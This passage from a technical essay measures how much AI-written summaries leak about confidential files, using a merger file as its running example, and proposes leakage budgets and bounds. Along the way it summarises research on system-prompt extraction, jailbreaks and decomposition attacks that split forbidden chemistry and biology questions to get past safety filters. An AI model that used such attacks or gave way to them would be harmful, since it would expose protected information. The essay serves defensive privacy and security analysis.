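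The best reader varied by model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reader that used meaning scored 12.5%, close to chance, while the reader that used length scored 57.5%. An analyst who tried only the meaning reader would have concluded that Gemini's replies were safe.

Collecting enough replies can be inexpensive. On the models that leaked, the readers stopped improving after 200 to 400 different two-digit secrets, and more data did not help on the resistant models. At August 2026 prices, 10,000 replies cost $134 from Opus and $7 from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The four-digit attack that based each request on the digits already recovered needed 200,000 replies, which cost about $5,000 from Opus. Summaries of long files would cost more because the model has to read each file. An attacker pays only once per model, since a reader trained on the public version works on every customer's replies. Readers trained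 on one model also partly worked on others.

In a separate experiment, Fairoze and colleagues used planted instructions to measure how much information a model can transmit when manipulated to do so. A company should not count this amount as leakage from ordinary use.

### Channel entropy and exact matches

Fairoze and colleagues also report what they call channel entropy. For each digit, the reader gives a probability to each of the ten possible values. Channel entropy is the average of log₂(1/q), summed over the digits, where q is the probability given to the true value. A reader that gives every value 10% scores 3.32 bits per digit, and one that is always certain and right scores 0, so a lower figure means more leakage.

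Despite its name, channel entropy depends on the reader as well as on the channel. The lower bound that Jeong and colleagues use, based on a trained model's average log-probability for the true secret, becomes

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) − channel entropy.

A two-digit secret has 6.64 bits of entropy, which gives these lower bounds:

| Model | Digits named correctly | Channel entropy | Mutual information, at least |
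|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 bits | 6.10 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 bits | 4.58 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 bits | 3.70 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 bits | 3.55 bits |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 bits | 1.43 bits |

The two middle columns are inconsistent. GPT-5.4's digits were slightly easier to name than Sonnet's, but its channel entropy is higher. For Grok 4, naming 94.5% of the digits requires at least 5.7 bits of mutual information, which is four times the figure in the last column.

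One cause is that accuracy counts only the reader's top choice, while channel entropy also depends on the reader's confidence. A reader that always gives the true digit 50% probability and splits the rest evenly names every digit correctly, but scores 1 bit per digit instead of 0. Overconfidence is worse. A reader that always gives its top choice 99.9% probability but is right only half the time scores about 6.6 bits per digit, twice the score of a uniform guess, even though it is right five times as often. The best accuracy and the best channel entropy may also come from different requests or readers.

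An analyst can reduce the problem by rescaling the reader's probabilities on the validation set so that its confidence matches how often it is right. Accuracy and channel entropy each give a valid lower bound on mutual information, and the larger bound is more informative.

### Does suppression explain the leakage?

Fairoze and colleagues think the models leak because they avoid the number they are protecting. If a model lists random two-digit numbers and never writes 47, the absence is a clue that 47 is the secret. Fairoze and colleagues measure suppression as the shortfall in how often the model writes the secret, from 0 if it appears as often as chance predicts to 1 if it never appears.

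Several results fit this explanation. Across the eight models, those that suppressed the protected number more also tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When the prompt also contained other numbers of the same length, readers could recover only the protected one. Opus wrote the protected number 2 to 11 times less often than the other numbers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it. More forceful confidentiality instructions also increased leakage for most of the models that leaked. With GPT-5.4, readers recovered 8% of the digits when the secret was an entry in a memory file and 62% under a long formal policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception and leaked heavily whatever the wording.

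The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes mostly from the difference between models that leak a lot and models that hardly leak. Among the three leakiest models it falls to 0.50, but three data points are too few for that figure to be meaningful. Opus also suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

Avoiding only the secret number would not reveal enough, either. If a model wrote 200 random two-digit numbers and left out the secret, about 13 other numbers would also be missing by chance, so a reader would have less than a one in ten chance of picking the right one. An eight-digit number would be missing from almost any list, so its absence would reveal practically nothing. The models must therefore distort their output more broadly, perhaps by avoiding numbers that resemble the secret. Avoidance also doesn't obviously explain how readers recovered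 secrets from replies with all the digits removed.

In the open-weight model OLMo 3 32B, channel entropy for two-digit secrets fell from 2.91 to 1.37 bits over the later stages of training. But 2.91 bits already implies a leak of 3.7 bits, from a version that had not been trained to follow instructions. That version may have been repeating the number instead of avoiding it.

The variation most relevant to a summarizer put the secret in a memory file among personal details and other numbers. Readers then recovered four-digit secrets from Opus only 0.3% of the time and from Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.2% of the time. These rates are about 30 and 115 times chance, or 4.9 and 6.8 bits, but the reader would still almost always guess wrong. A merger file is more like this case than like a prompt that contains a single secret code. If suppression is the cause, the company should avoid naming the target in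 its confidentiality instruction, since that would point the model to the value it should avoid.

### Personal facts in routine writing

Fairoze and colleagues also tested ordinary prose. They gave Opus random selections from 15 facts about one invented user and asked it to carry out routine writing tasks, such as an email explaining changes in the user's productivity. A trained reader then judged whether each fact had been in the prompt. For comparison, a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, checked the same text for explicit disclosure.

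The trained reader marked as present 63.8% of the facts that were present and 31.9% of those that were absent. The difference, 0.319, is its advantage over guessing. The judge that looked for disclosure had an advantage of 0.058. If each fact is present half the time, these advantages correspond to 0.40 bits of min-entropy leakage for the reader and 0.08 for the judge, or at least 0.07 and 0.01 bits of mutual information. At the judge's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the trained reader found 14% of the facts that were present and the judge found 8%.

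In one email, the model wrote that the user had taken four days off for court appearances, and both readers noticed. The prompt also included the fact that the user had read two books about adoption. The email never mentioned the books, but the trained reader still detected that this fact was in the prompt.

This experiment is closer to a merger summary than the random-number experiment, but it is small. It covers one model and one user, so the reader could learn how these particular facts affect Opus's writing. A yes/no answer about whether a fact was in the prompt also reveals less than the content of an unknown fact. Some of the facts were relevant to the task, so part of the measured leakage may have been content the email was supposed to include.

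### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West looked for leakage through theme and setting. Their guessers had no training in matching a secret word to one of two stories, so the results show what readers can do without it.

The highest score was 79%, for stories by Llama 4 Maverick. With two equally likely answers and equal error rates for both, this corresponds to 1 − h(0.79) = 0.26 bits of mutual information. The min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.79/0.5) = 0.66 bits. Unequal error rates would raise the mutual information but leave the min-entropy leakage unchanged. Both figures are for a choice between two stories, which can reveal at most 1 bit. They do not measure how much a story reveals about a word that could be anything.

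Holtzman and West also gave the guessers up to 20 attempts to name the word. The guessers succeeded with 14 of 30 stories by Claude Opus 4.6 but only one of 30 by GPT-5.4. There is no obvious way to convert these results to bits, because that would require the probability of guessing each word without the story.

The main test has 420 trials per model, but they reuse the same 15 stories. These form 105 pairs, and each pair appears with both words and in both orders. A story that is easy to recognise affects 56 trials, so the uncertainty is greater than it would be with 420 independent trials. Drawing the nouns at random from a frequency list lowered Llama 4's score from 79% to 66%, or from 0.26 to 0.08 bits of mutual information.

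Other models besides GPT-5.4 also revealed the word by avoiding it. Under the same instruction to avoid every associated theme, scores fell to 25% for Opus, 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 27% for Llama 4. With the answers reversed, these stories still leak about 0.16 to 0.19 bits of mutual information. Only DeepSeek V3.2 stayed close to 50%. An untrained reader has to be told to reverse its answers, whereas a trained one would learn to do so from its training examples.

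When Sonnet had to hide its secret word, it set at least 10 of 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the word was. But the story hiding the word "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. No single story revealed this secret, but a reader who had seen the others could have worked it out by elimination.

Short jokes showed no leakage, but jokes several paragraphs long did, scoring 72% for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek. Freedom to choose a subject therefore seems to matter more than genre. Model size also mattered, as Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, but one with 70 billion scored 84%.

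Secrecy instructions had the opposite effect to the one Fairoze and colleagues found with numbers. Without an instruction to keep the word secret, guessers matched stories to words 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five main models. Adding one lowered the guessers' accuracy by 20 to 27 points for Llama 4, DeepSeek and Sonnet and made no difference for Opus. A company therefore cannot assume that a confidentiality instruction will help or that it will hurt, and should test its summarizer with the exact wording it plans to use.

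### Tests on summaries and newer models

Neither Fairoze and colleagues nor Holtzman and West tested summaries of long restricted documents, and the commercial models they used date from spring 2026 or earlier. Other studies fill parts of that gap.

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained readers on model-written summaries of hospital stays. Llama 3.1 8B summarized up to about 1,000 tokens of a patient's discharge notes in at most 256 tokens. The secret was the patient's race as recorded by the hospital, in five groups of equal size. A simple reader based on words and word pairs identified the recorded race correctly 33.5% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is a leakage of 0.75 bits, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.83.

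Fewer than 1% of the summaries mentioned a racial group, so the reader must have relied mostly on indirect clues. Liu and colleagues suggest that these clues were illnesses, medication and social history. Telling the model to stay neutral about demographics lowered the score only to 33.1%. A reader trained on the clinicians' own summaries scored 32.8%, so the model revealed about as much as the clinicians did. To remove this leak, a summarizer might have to leave out medical details that its users need.

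These bits are calculated as if all five groups were equally likely, but 72% of patients in the full set of records are white. A reader who starts from that figure may keep guessing "white" after almost every summary, and then the min-entropy leakage would be near zero even though the summaries still change the probabilities.

In *Nothing to See Here*, Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on 100 tasks for a more obvious kind of leak. A user asks for an item in a document and then withdraws it, and the model removes the item but mentions the removal in its reply. An untrained reader who saw only the final reply recovered the withdrawn item about 13% of the time. For summaries written for outside readers under a confidentiality policy, the rate was 8%.

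Most of these leaks came from notes before or after the document, such as a sentence confirming that the model had left out a certain medical appointment. Where Zhang and colleagues could delete the sentence about the edit without losing required content, doing so reduced the number of recovered items from 303 to 24 out of 1,239, while deleting an unrelated sentence reduced it only to 293. When the user had ruled the item out without ever asking for it, the reader recovered it 4% of the time. A merger summarizer with a standing instruction not to name the target is closer to that case. Sending recipients only the body of the reply would prevent many such leaks with little downside.

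The 13% cannot be converted to bits because the withdrawn items had no fixed list of alternatives. It may also be too low, since two people who read a sample of the replies named the item in 8.2% of cases, while the automatic reader named it in 6.6%.

*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested whether models could rewrite emails and essays to remove everything that a policy protects. The most thorough method, two rounds of rewriting by GPT-5-mini, removed 81% of the protected facts but kept only 38% of the other facts. A language model judged whether each fact could still be inferred from the text. This judge finds paraphrases and direct implications, but like the judge in the test of personal facts, it could miss statistical traces that only a trained reader would detect.

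None of these studies trains a reader on a current leading model's summaries of long confidential files. The results on model size give no reason to expect newer models to leak less, but a summary's subject is fixed, which should limit leakage through theme. A company would have to run the planted-secret test on its own summarizer to find out which matters more.

### What a stronger reader might find

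A weak reader can produce a low score even when the summaries reveal more. Liu and colleagues changed one version of their summarizer so that an internal representation revealed less about race. A language model trained on medical text then correctly identified the patient's race from that version's summaries 21.3% of the time, barely above chance. The simple reader that used words and word pairs was correct 28.7% of the time on the same summaries. The language model measured 0.09 bits of leakage, and the simple reader measured 0.52. The more sophisticated reader was the weaker one here, so a company should try several types of reader before calling a result low.

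If the secret has few possible values and the company has access to the model's probabilities, it can calculate the best reader instead of training one. For each summary, it computes p(y|x) for all 64 versions of the file, which differ only in the target and the details that go with it. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probability of each target. For 400 test summaries, this takes 25,600 calculations. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* uses the same principle to check its privacy bound. It notes that an attack gives only a lower bound on leakage, while the average uncertainty left by the exact probabilities gives the leakage itself, apart from sampling error. The calculated reader knows everything in the file except the target. If the target is independent of the rest, this reader's average success is at least as high as that of any reader who knows less.

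Trained readers can also test whether a theoretical upper bound holds in practice. *ContextLeak* (2025) plants recognisable strings in a model's context to audit methods that are supposed to limit what the model reveals about it. The merger company could likewise audit the decoder that caps leakage at 10 bits. If the cap holds, a reader should name the target, price and layoffs together in at most about 3 of 400 summaries. If it named all three in 10 summaries, the measured leak would be 11.7 bits. A score that high would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests, so the company should look for a fault in the decoder.

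## Adding up leakage over many summaries and setting a limit

Each bound or test so far has covered one summary, but a merger can take months. A reader who gets weekly updates for 20 weeks has 20 summaries, and may also repeat a question, rephrase it or compare summaries with a colleague. The output Y is then the whole collection, and the company has to work out how much it reveals.

### When leakage adds up

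Suppose the model writes two summaries of the same file, Y₁ and Y₂, in separate sessions. They are conditionally independent if, for someone who already knows the file, the wording of one is no help in predicting the wording of the other. For this case, Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, show that

I(X;Y₁,Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂) − I(Y₁;Y₂).

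The last term is the overlap between the summaries. It is never negative, so the total cannot exceed the sum of the separate leakages. Two summaries from the four-firm channel leak 0.98 bits each but only 1.33 bits together, because they overlap by 0.63 bits.

A similar rule holds for min-capacity, which Kawamoto and colleagues credit to *Min-entropy as a resource* (Espinoza and Smith, 2013). If several outputs about one secret are conditionally independent given the secret, their joint min-capacity is at most the sum of their separate min-capacities. The min-capacity formula adds up the largest probability in each column. For a pair of summaries, each probability is a product, and the largest product cannot exceed the product of the largest factors.

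When each summary is about a different secret, the combined min-capacity is exactly the sum of the individual min-capacities, a result first published in Barthe and Köpf's *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2011). A thousand summaries of different files, at 1 bit each, therefore have a min-capacity of 1,000 bits for the whole archive. If the files are unrelated, each one still leaks at most 1 bit. If two files describe mergers by the same buyer, the bound for either file is 2 bits, because each summary may also reveal something about the other file.

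The rule does not hold for min-entropy leakage computed for a particular prior. Kawamoto and colleagues give an example that fits the layoffs. Suppose the reader thinks layoffs are only 10% likely, and each summary contains a hint that is right 90% of the time. One hint of layoffs raises the probability to 50%, which does not improve the reader's best guess, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. Two hints of layoffs raise it to 90%. The reader's overall chance of guessing correctly goes from 90% to 97.2%, so the two summaries together leak 0.11 bits, although each leaks nothing separately. An analyst who wants to add up leakage should therefore use min-capacity or mutual information.

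The sum of min-capacities can be far above the true leakage when the reader already has strong beliefs. In another example from Kawamoto and colleagues, a secret has three possible values with probabilities 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50, and the reader sees ten outputs. The true min-entropy leakage is 0.13 bits, but the min-capacities add up to 4.11 bits, more than the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three values. They lower the bound to 0.74 bits by setting aside the least likely value and allowing for the resulting error.

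### Summaries that depend on each other

Conditional independence fails if the model can see what it wrote before. Suppose the model picks "staff" or "teams" by a fair coin toss in the first summary. In the second, it repeats the word if the company plans layoffs and switches if it does not. Each summary alone leaks nothing, because both words are equally likely whether or not layoffs are planned, but anyone who has both summaries can tell whether layoffs are coming. Kawamoto and colleagues use the same construction, with bits instead of words, to show that two outputs that each leak nothing can together leak 1 bit.

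The analyst can avoid this problem by measuring the leakage from each new summary given the earlier ones. For mutual information, the second term becomes I(X;Y₂|Y₁), which is 1 bit in this example. For min-capacity, the analyst uses conditional maximal leakage, treating the first summary as part of what the reader already knows. The total is then a valid bound even when the model has access to its earlier summaries or the reader chooses each question after reading the previous answer. *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage*, a talk by Smith (2012), covered bounds for both repeated independent runs and this adaptive case.

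The decoder that limits each token's log-ratio satisfies the condition automatically. Twenty summaries of 200 tokens each can be treated as one text of 4,000 tokens. If the reference model is also given the earlier summaries, which the reader has already seen, the log-ratios for all 4,000 tokens add up. To keep the total within 10 bits, the company would have to lower the limit from 0.05 to 0.0025 bits per token.

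### Twenty forms of ten bits

Two ten-bit forms have a combined limit of 20 bits, which is more than the 17 bits in the merger secret. After 20 weekly forms, the limit is 200 bits, nearly 12 times the size of the secret.

This means the size of the forms no longer guarantees anything, though the forms have not necessarily revealed the secret. A tighter count helps a little. Suppose software ensures that each new form differs from the last in at most one field. Each weekly form after the first then has 16 possibilities: no change, or one of three other options in one of five fields. The limit falls to 10 + 19 × 4 = 86 bits, which is still five times too many. But if software fills in every field from the permitted list, the conditional leakage is zero however many forms the company sends.

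### Storing a summary and writing it again

A company that stores one summary and sends the same text to everyone who asks leaks nothing more after the first copy, because an identical copy cannot change what a reader of the first believes about the file. Writing a new summary for each request can leak more, because the model samples again and the new text can give the reader more evidence about a secret that the sampling hid in the first summary.

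In the "staff" example, where the word has probability 0.6 with layoffs and 0.4 without, a reader who requests many fresh summaries can count the words and go with the majority:

| Fresh summaries | Chance of guessing layoffs correctly | Mutual information | Sum of separate figures | Min-capacity | Sum of separate figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.03 bits | 0.26 bits | 0.26 bits |
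| 5 | 68% | 0.13 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.45 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 20 | 81% | 0.42 bits | 0.58 bits | 0.70 bits | 5.3 bits |
| 100 | 98% | 0.92 bits | 2.9 bits | 0.97 bits | 26 bits |

Sampling noise that protects the secret in one summary therefore gives almost no protection when a reader has 100 summaries. Min-capacity grows unevenly at first because a second fresh summary alone doesn't improve the reader's chance of guessing the secret in one try. A reader who sees one "staff" and one "teams" knows no more about the secret than before reading either summary.

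The sums keep growing, but true leakage levels off as the reader learns everything the summaries can reveal. Wu, Wagner and colleagues prove in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (2022) that both measures approach their ceilings exponentially fast. The speed depends on the two secrets whose outputs are hardest to tell apart. In the "staff" example, the remaining uncertainty eventually halves about every 34 summaries.

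The ceiling depends only on differences between secrets that affect the summaries. In the four-firm channel, each output has the same probability for bank A as for bank B, so no number of fresh summaries can distinguish them, and mutual information levels off at 1.5 bits instead of 2. But in a real file, almost any difference will slightly alter some word's probability. A reader who can compute those probabilities could learn nearly the whole secret from enough fresh summaries.

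The company should replace the stored summary only when the permitted content changes. If it writes a new summary whenever anyone edits the file, a reader who receives one in a week when no dates have moved learns that something else has changed. Comparing the old and new versions might also reveal which other facts changed, so the new summary counts toward the total leakage.

### Other questions and other readers

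If a reader of a stored summary asks for more detail about the regulators and the model goes back to the merger file, the answer is a new output with its own leakage. The company can instead give the question to a second model that has only the stored summary and the permitted list. However many questions the reader asks, this model's answers cannot reveal more about the restricted content than the summary already does, though it will sometimes have to reply that it does not know.

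Readers can also combine what they learn from different summaries. Suppose one reader learns the target's sector and another learns its region, and each of the 64 combinations of eight sectors and eight regions fits exactly one firm. Alone, each reader has a 1 in 8 chance of naming the target, but together they can name it with certainty. The figure of 3 bits leaked to each reader is correct, but together they have learned all 6 bits. A separate allowance for each account therefore doesn't protect the file if one person can open several accounts or colleagues share their answers. The company should count all outputs about a file together unless it has good reason to believe that the readers cannot communicate.

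Pooling also affects the permitted content. If one reader may know the dates and another may know the reasons for them, Z has to include both lists. Two lists that are harmless separately may reveal a secret together, as the two summaries did in the coin-toss example.

### How many queries an attack needs

If leakage adds up, the leakage per answer should determine how many answers an attacker needs. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tested this on seven language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. Their attacks aimed to extract the hidden system prompt, make the model produce harmful content (a jailbreak), or recover text it had been trained to forget (relearning).

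The attackers saw either the answer alone or the answer with token probabilities, the model's reasoning, or both. For each case, Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the mutual information between what the attacker sees in one query and whether the attack succeeds. They compared this estimate with the number of queries the attack took, up to a maximum of 2,000.

When attackers adapted each query to earlier replies, the number of queries they needed was almost exactly proportional to 1/leakage, so doubling the leakage roughly halved the number. This relationship gives a slope of −1 on a log-log plot, and the measured slopes ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. Attackers who saw only answers needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw token probabilities needed about 100, and those who saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen. Attackers who only paraphrased a fixed set of requests did not follow the pattern,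 and their slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

The paper reports that no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, but its results include one exception, DeepSeek-R1, with a p-value of 0.039. That is the smallest p-value from three tests of the model, and one such value would be expected by chance among some 20 tests, so the exception hardly weakens the pattern.

The theory behind the pattern has a more serious problem. Kaneko and Baldwin state that an attacker who wants an error rate of at most ε needs at least

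log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the largest leakage per query. Suppose a reply states outright whether the company plans layoffs. It leaks 1 bit and settles the question in one query, with no chance of error. For an error rate of 1%, the formula demands at least log₂ 100 = 6.6 queries, so it cannot be a valid lower bound for yes/no secrets.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Fano's inequality correctly gives, for a yes/no secret with equal odds,

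N × I ≥ 1 − h(ε),

where N is the number of queries and h is the coin entropy from the witness example. The proof then replaces the right-hand side with log₂(1/ε), which is larger and does not follow. For an error rate of 1%, the correct requirement is 0.92 bits in total, which one fully revealing reply satisfies.

The "staff" example shows how much this matters when the leakage is small. For an error rate of 1%, the published formula gives a minimum of 229 fresh summaries, and the corrected one gives a minimum of 32. A reader who counts words needs about 130, so a company that relied on the published formula and allowed 200 requests would have revealed the secret.

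The version for secrets with K equally likely values is sounder:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

For the 17-bit merger secret and a 1% error rate, the reader needs at least 15.8 bits in total. That takes at least 32 summaries if each leaks half a bit, or two of the ten-bit forms. Kaneko and Baldwin simplify this to log₂(1/ε)/I for large K. At a 1% error rate, the simplification requires more than 200 possible values, so it works for the price but not for the 64 targets.

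A company can rely on even the correct formulas only if the value used for I is an upper bound on the true leakage. Kaneko and Baldwin used the largest estimate from MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, which are all designed to give lower bounds. If the true leakage is ten times the estimate, the attack might need only a tenth as many queries. The experiments are good evidence that greater leakage makes attacks faster, but a company cannot use them to work out how many requests are safe. They also measured success at extracting prompts, jailbreaking and relearning, not at inferring facts from summaries.

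### Leakage budgets

A leakage budget is a limit on the total leakage for a file. The company adds each new output's leakage to a ledger and stops before the total exceeds the limit.

An early proposal for language models came from Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They studied attackers who split a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones and combined the answers. The test questions were multiple-choice and concerned dangerous biology and chemistry, and each attack typically used six exchanges. They scored an attack by how much it raised the attacking model's confidence in the correct answer:

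p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before)).

A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% have the same ratio, but the factor in front gives them different scores. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting the biology questions scored 0.95 on average, while a standard jailbreak scored 0.43 and set off the safety filter more often. Checking each answer separately would therefore miss much of the leakage.

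Glukhov and colleagues proposed bounding the expected leakage over a limited number of queries, and called this information censorship. Their example defence returns an empty reply with a probability that depends on the worst-case leakage. They also proved that any such defence makes the model less useful, because harmless users often need the same information as attackers.

In *MNC* (short for minimum-necessary communication), Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a ledger for groups of AI agents that message one another. For each message, the application supplies a few candidate versions, such as a full explanation, a redacted summary or a bare confirmation. The system discards any that would not let the recipient do its job and sends the least risky of the rest.

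The history-aware version scores each candidate together with everything already sent. If r is the estimated risk, H the history and d the new message, the charge is

max(0, r(H with d) − r(H)).

The charges cannot be negative, so a message that lowers the estimated risk does not add to the budget for later ones. If every candidate would exceed the budget, the system hands the task to a trusted broker, asks the user or sends nothing. In the coin-toss example, this ledger would charge nothing for the first summary and the full amount for the second, provided the risk estimate accounted for what the two reveal together.

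Xu and colleagues tested the system with three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on 200 office-style scenarios. Five attackers tried to infer the private facts from the agents' internal messages. The study measured leakage as the best attacker's gain in accuracy over an attacker who saw only the public result. When agents shared everything, the gain was 32.6 percentage points and the agents completed 37% of tasks. Choosing the least risky message without a ledger reduced the gain to 3.5 points and raised task completion to 57%, so most of the benefit came from the short list of messages.

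A further test varied the budget:

| Budget | Tasks completed | Best attacker's gain | Runs where the system sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 points | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 points | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 points | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 points | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 points | 4.7% |

Raising the budget from 1.0 to 2.0 increased leakage without completing more tasks. The budget is measured in calibrated risk scores, not bits. No run exceeded its budget, but the budget limits only the estimated risk, and a stronger attacker might gain more than these five did. Xu and colleagues do not claim a universal privacy guarantee.

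Their system also limits pooling by having software check where each message may go and how long the recipient may keep it. When they held the text fixed and tried forbidden forwarding, logging and storage, 99.9% of attempts succeeded under a method that only rewrote the text, compared with 0.4% under MNC. These checks work between software agents, so they cannot stop people from repeating what they read in a summary.

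In a ledger kept in bits, the company should record for each output an upper bound on its min-capacity, given the earlier outputs. If it records a fixed amount, such as 10 bits per form, it also reaches the limit after the same number of forms whatever the file contains. If the amount depends on each summary's measured log-ratio, a revealing file reaches the limit sooner, and the reader can learn something about the file from the refusal.

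### What limit is low enough

The US Department of Defense faced a similar question in the 1980s about covert channels, which let a program pass information in violation of a system's security policy. For example, a program with access to secrets might leak them by varying how quickly it responds. The department's criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, date from August 1983 and became a Defense Department standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*.

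The Orange Book's *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets three thresholds:

| Rate | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | High, and unsuitable for a system that calls itself secure |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit the channel's use, where possible |

The highest threshold roughly matched the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The others were compromises, because slowing a covert channel often slows the system for legitimate users too, and some channels were too deeply built into the design to remove easily.

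These rates are not useful for a merger file, because the whole secret is only 17 bits. A channel leaking 1 bit per second would reveal the target, price and layoffs in 17 seconds. A ten-bit form sent once a week carries about one sixty-thousandth of that rate, but two forms can still carry the whole secret.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argued that a channel with zero capacity is not necessarily safe. They describe a channel that takes one clock tick to send its first bit, two to send the second, four to send the third, and so on, doubling each time. Its long-run rate is zero, but it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. Another zero-capacity channel could send 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterward. They proposed a "small message criterion", which also considers the length of the message and how accurately it arrives.

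*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information escapes from systems that fail only if information escapes at a high enough continuous rate. The merger file is the first kind, so its limit should be a total for as long as the facts remain secret, with no new allowance each week.

A total in bits treats every bit alike, but the single bit about layoffs may do more harm than ten bits about the regulators' review. Gain functions, which score what each guess is worth to the reader, can value particular facts differently. Suppose naming the target is worth $1 million to a trader. With 64 equally likely firms, a guess is worth $15,625 before the summary. A limit of 2 bits caps that value at $62,500 afterward, and the company can weigh the increase against the benefit of sending the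 summary.

Each important fact needs its own gain function. Suppose the trader can also earn $10,000 by correctly guessing whether there will be layoffs. Before the summary, the two guesses are worth $20,625 together. A summary that completely reveals whether there will be layoffs raises this to $25,625. The combined g-leakage is only 0.31 bits because both totals include the value of guessing the target, while scoring the layoffs separately gives a leakage of one bit, the most possible for that fact.

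The company can then set a highest acceptable chance for each fact and convert it to bits. The starting chance should include what the dates reveal. If the timetable shows that the price is above a billion, 256 prices remain possible:

| Fact | Chance from the dates alone | Highest acceptable chance | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, price and layoffs | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 1,000 | 5.0 bits |
| Price | 1 in 256 | 1 in 50 | 2.4 bits |
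| Target | 1 in 64 | 1 in 16 | 2.0 bits |
| Layoffs | 1 in 2 | 55% | 0.14 bits |

The acceptable chances are business decisions and can't be derived mathematically. Applying the strictest limit to the whole file would leave 0.0007 bits per token for a 200-token summary, so the model could write almost nothing that the reference model would not. It is more practical to remove everything related to layoffs before the model reads the file and to use a limit of 2 bits for the rest.

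### A leakage statement for the merger file

Suppose the company does this and limits the decoder to 0.01 bits per token. It also runs the planted-secret test with 400 new summaries, all for prices above a billion. A complete statement would then have these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Conditional maximal leakage beyond the permitted dates |
| Secret | Target, price and layoffs, with every combination equally likely before the dates |
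| Output | One summary of 200 tokens, counted once for all readers together |
| Already revealed by the dates | 0.81 bits about the price on average |
| Assumptions | Fixed prompt and model version; no access to token probabilities, reasoning or timing; a reference file that contains only the dates; no trace of the layoffs in the model's input |
| Upper bound | 2 bits about the target and price together; 0 bits about the layoffs |
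| Lower bound | 0.7 bits about the target; no detectable leakage about the layoffs |
| Budget | 2 bits until the company announces the deal, all used by this summary |
| Later requests | The stored text, or answers from a model that has only that text and the current dates |

The lower bound for the target comes from a trained reader that correctly named 16 of the 400 targets, when about 6 would be expected by chance. The 95% interval for its success rate starts at 2.5%, which is 1.6 times the chance rate, or 0.7 bits. The true leakage about the target is therefore probably between 0.7 and 2 bits, if the assumptions hold. The upper bound of 2 bits allows 25 correct answers on average, so a better reader that named 40 would suggest a fault in the decoder or in one of the assumptions.

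For the layoffs, the reader was right 208 times out of 400. That is consistent with guessing, but the interval runs from 47% to 57%, so the test does not show that this reader stays below the company's limit of 55%. A test would need about 800 summaries to have a good chance of detecting a reader that was right 55% of the time. The upper bound of zero holds only if the company removed every trace of the layoffs from the file.

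The statement should also name the readers it does not protect against. Someone who already has a 50% chance of guessing the target correctly could still become certain under a limit of 2 bits. Keeping that chance below 60% would require a limit of 0.26 bits. If such readers are likely, the company should instead send the reference model's summary, which uses none of the budget.

When the dates change, the company can have the reference model write an update from the new dates and the stored summary, which again uses none of the budget. To have the main model read the file again, the company must first approve a larger total. A second summary under the same decoder would raise the limit for the target from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4.
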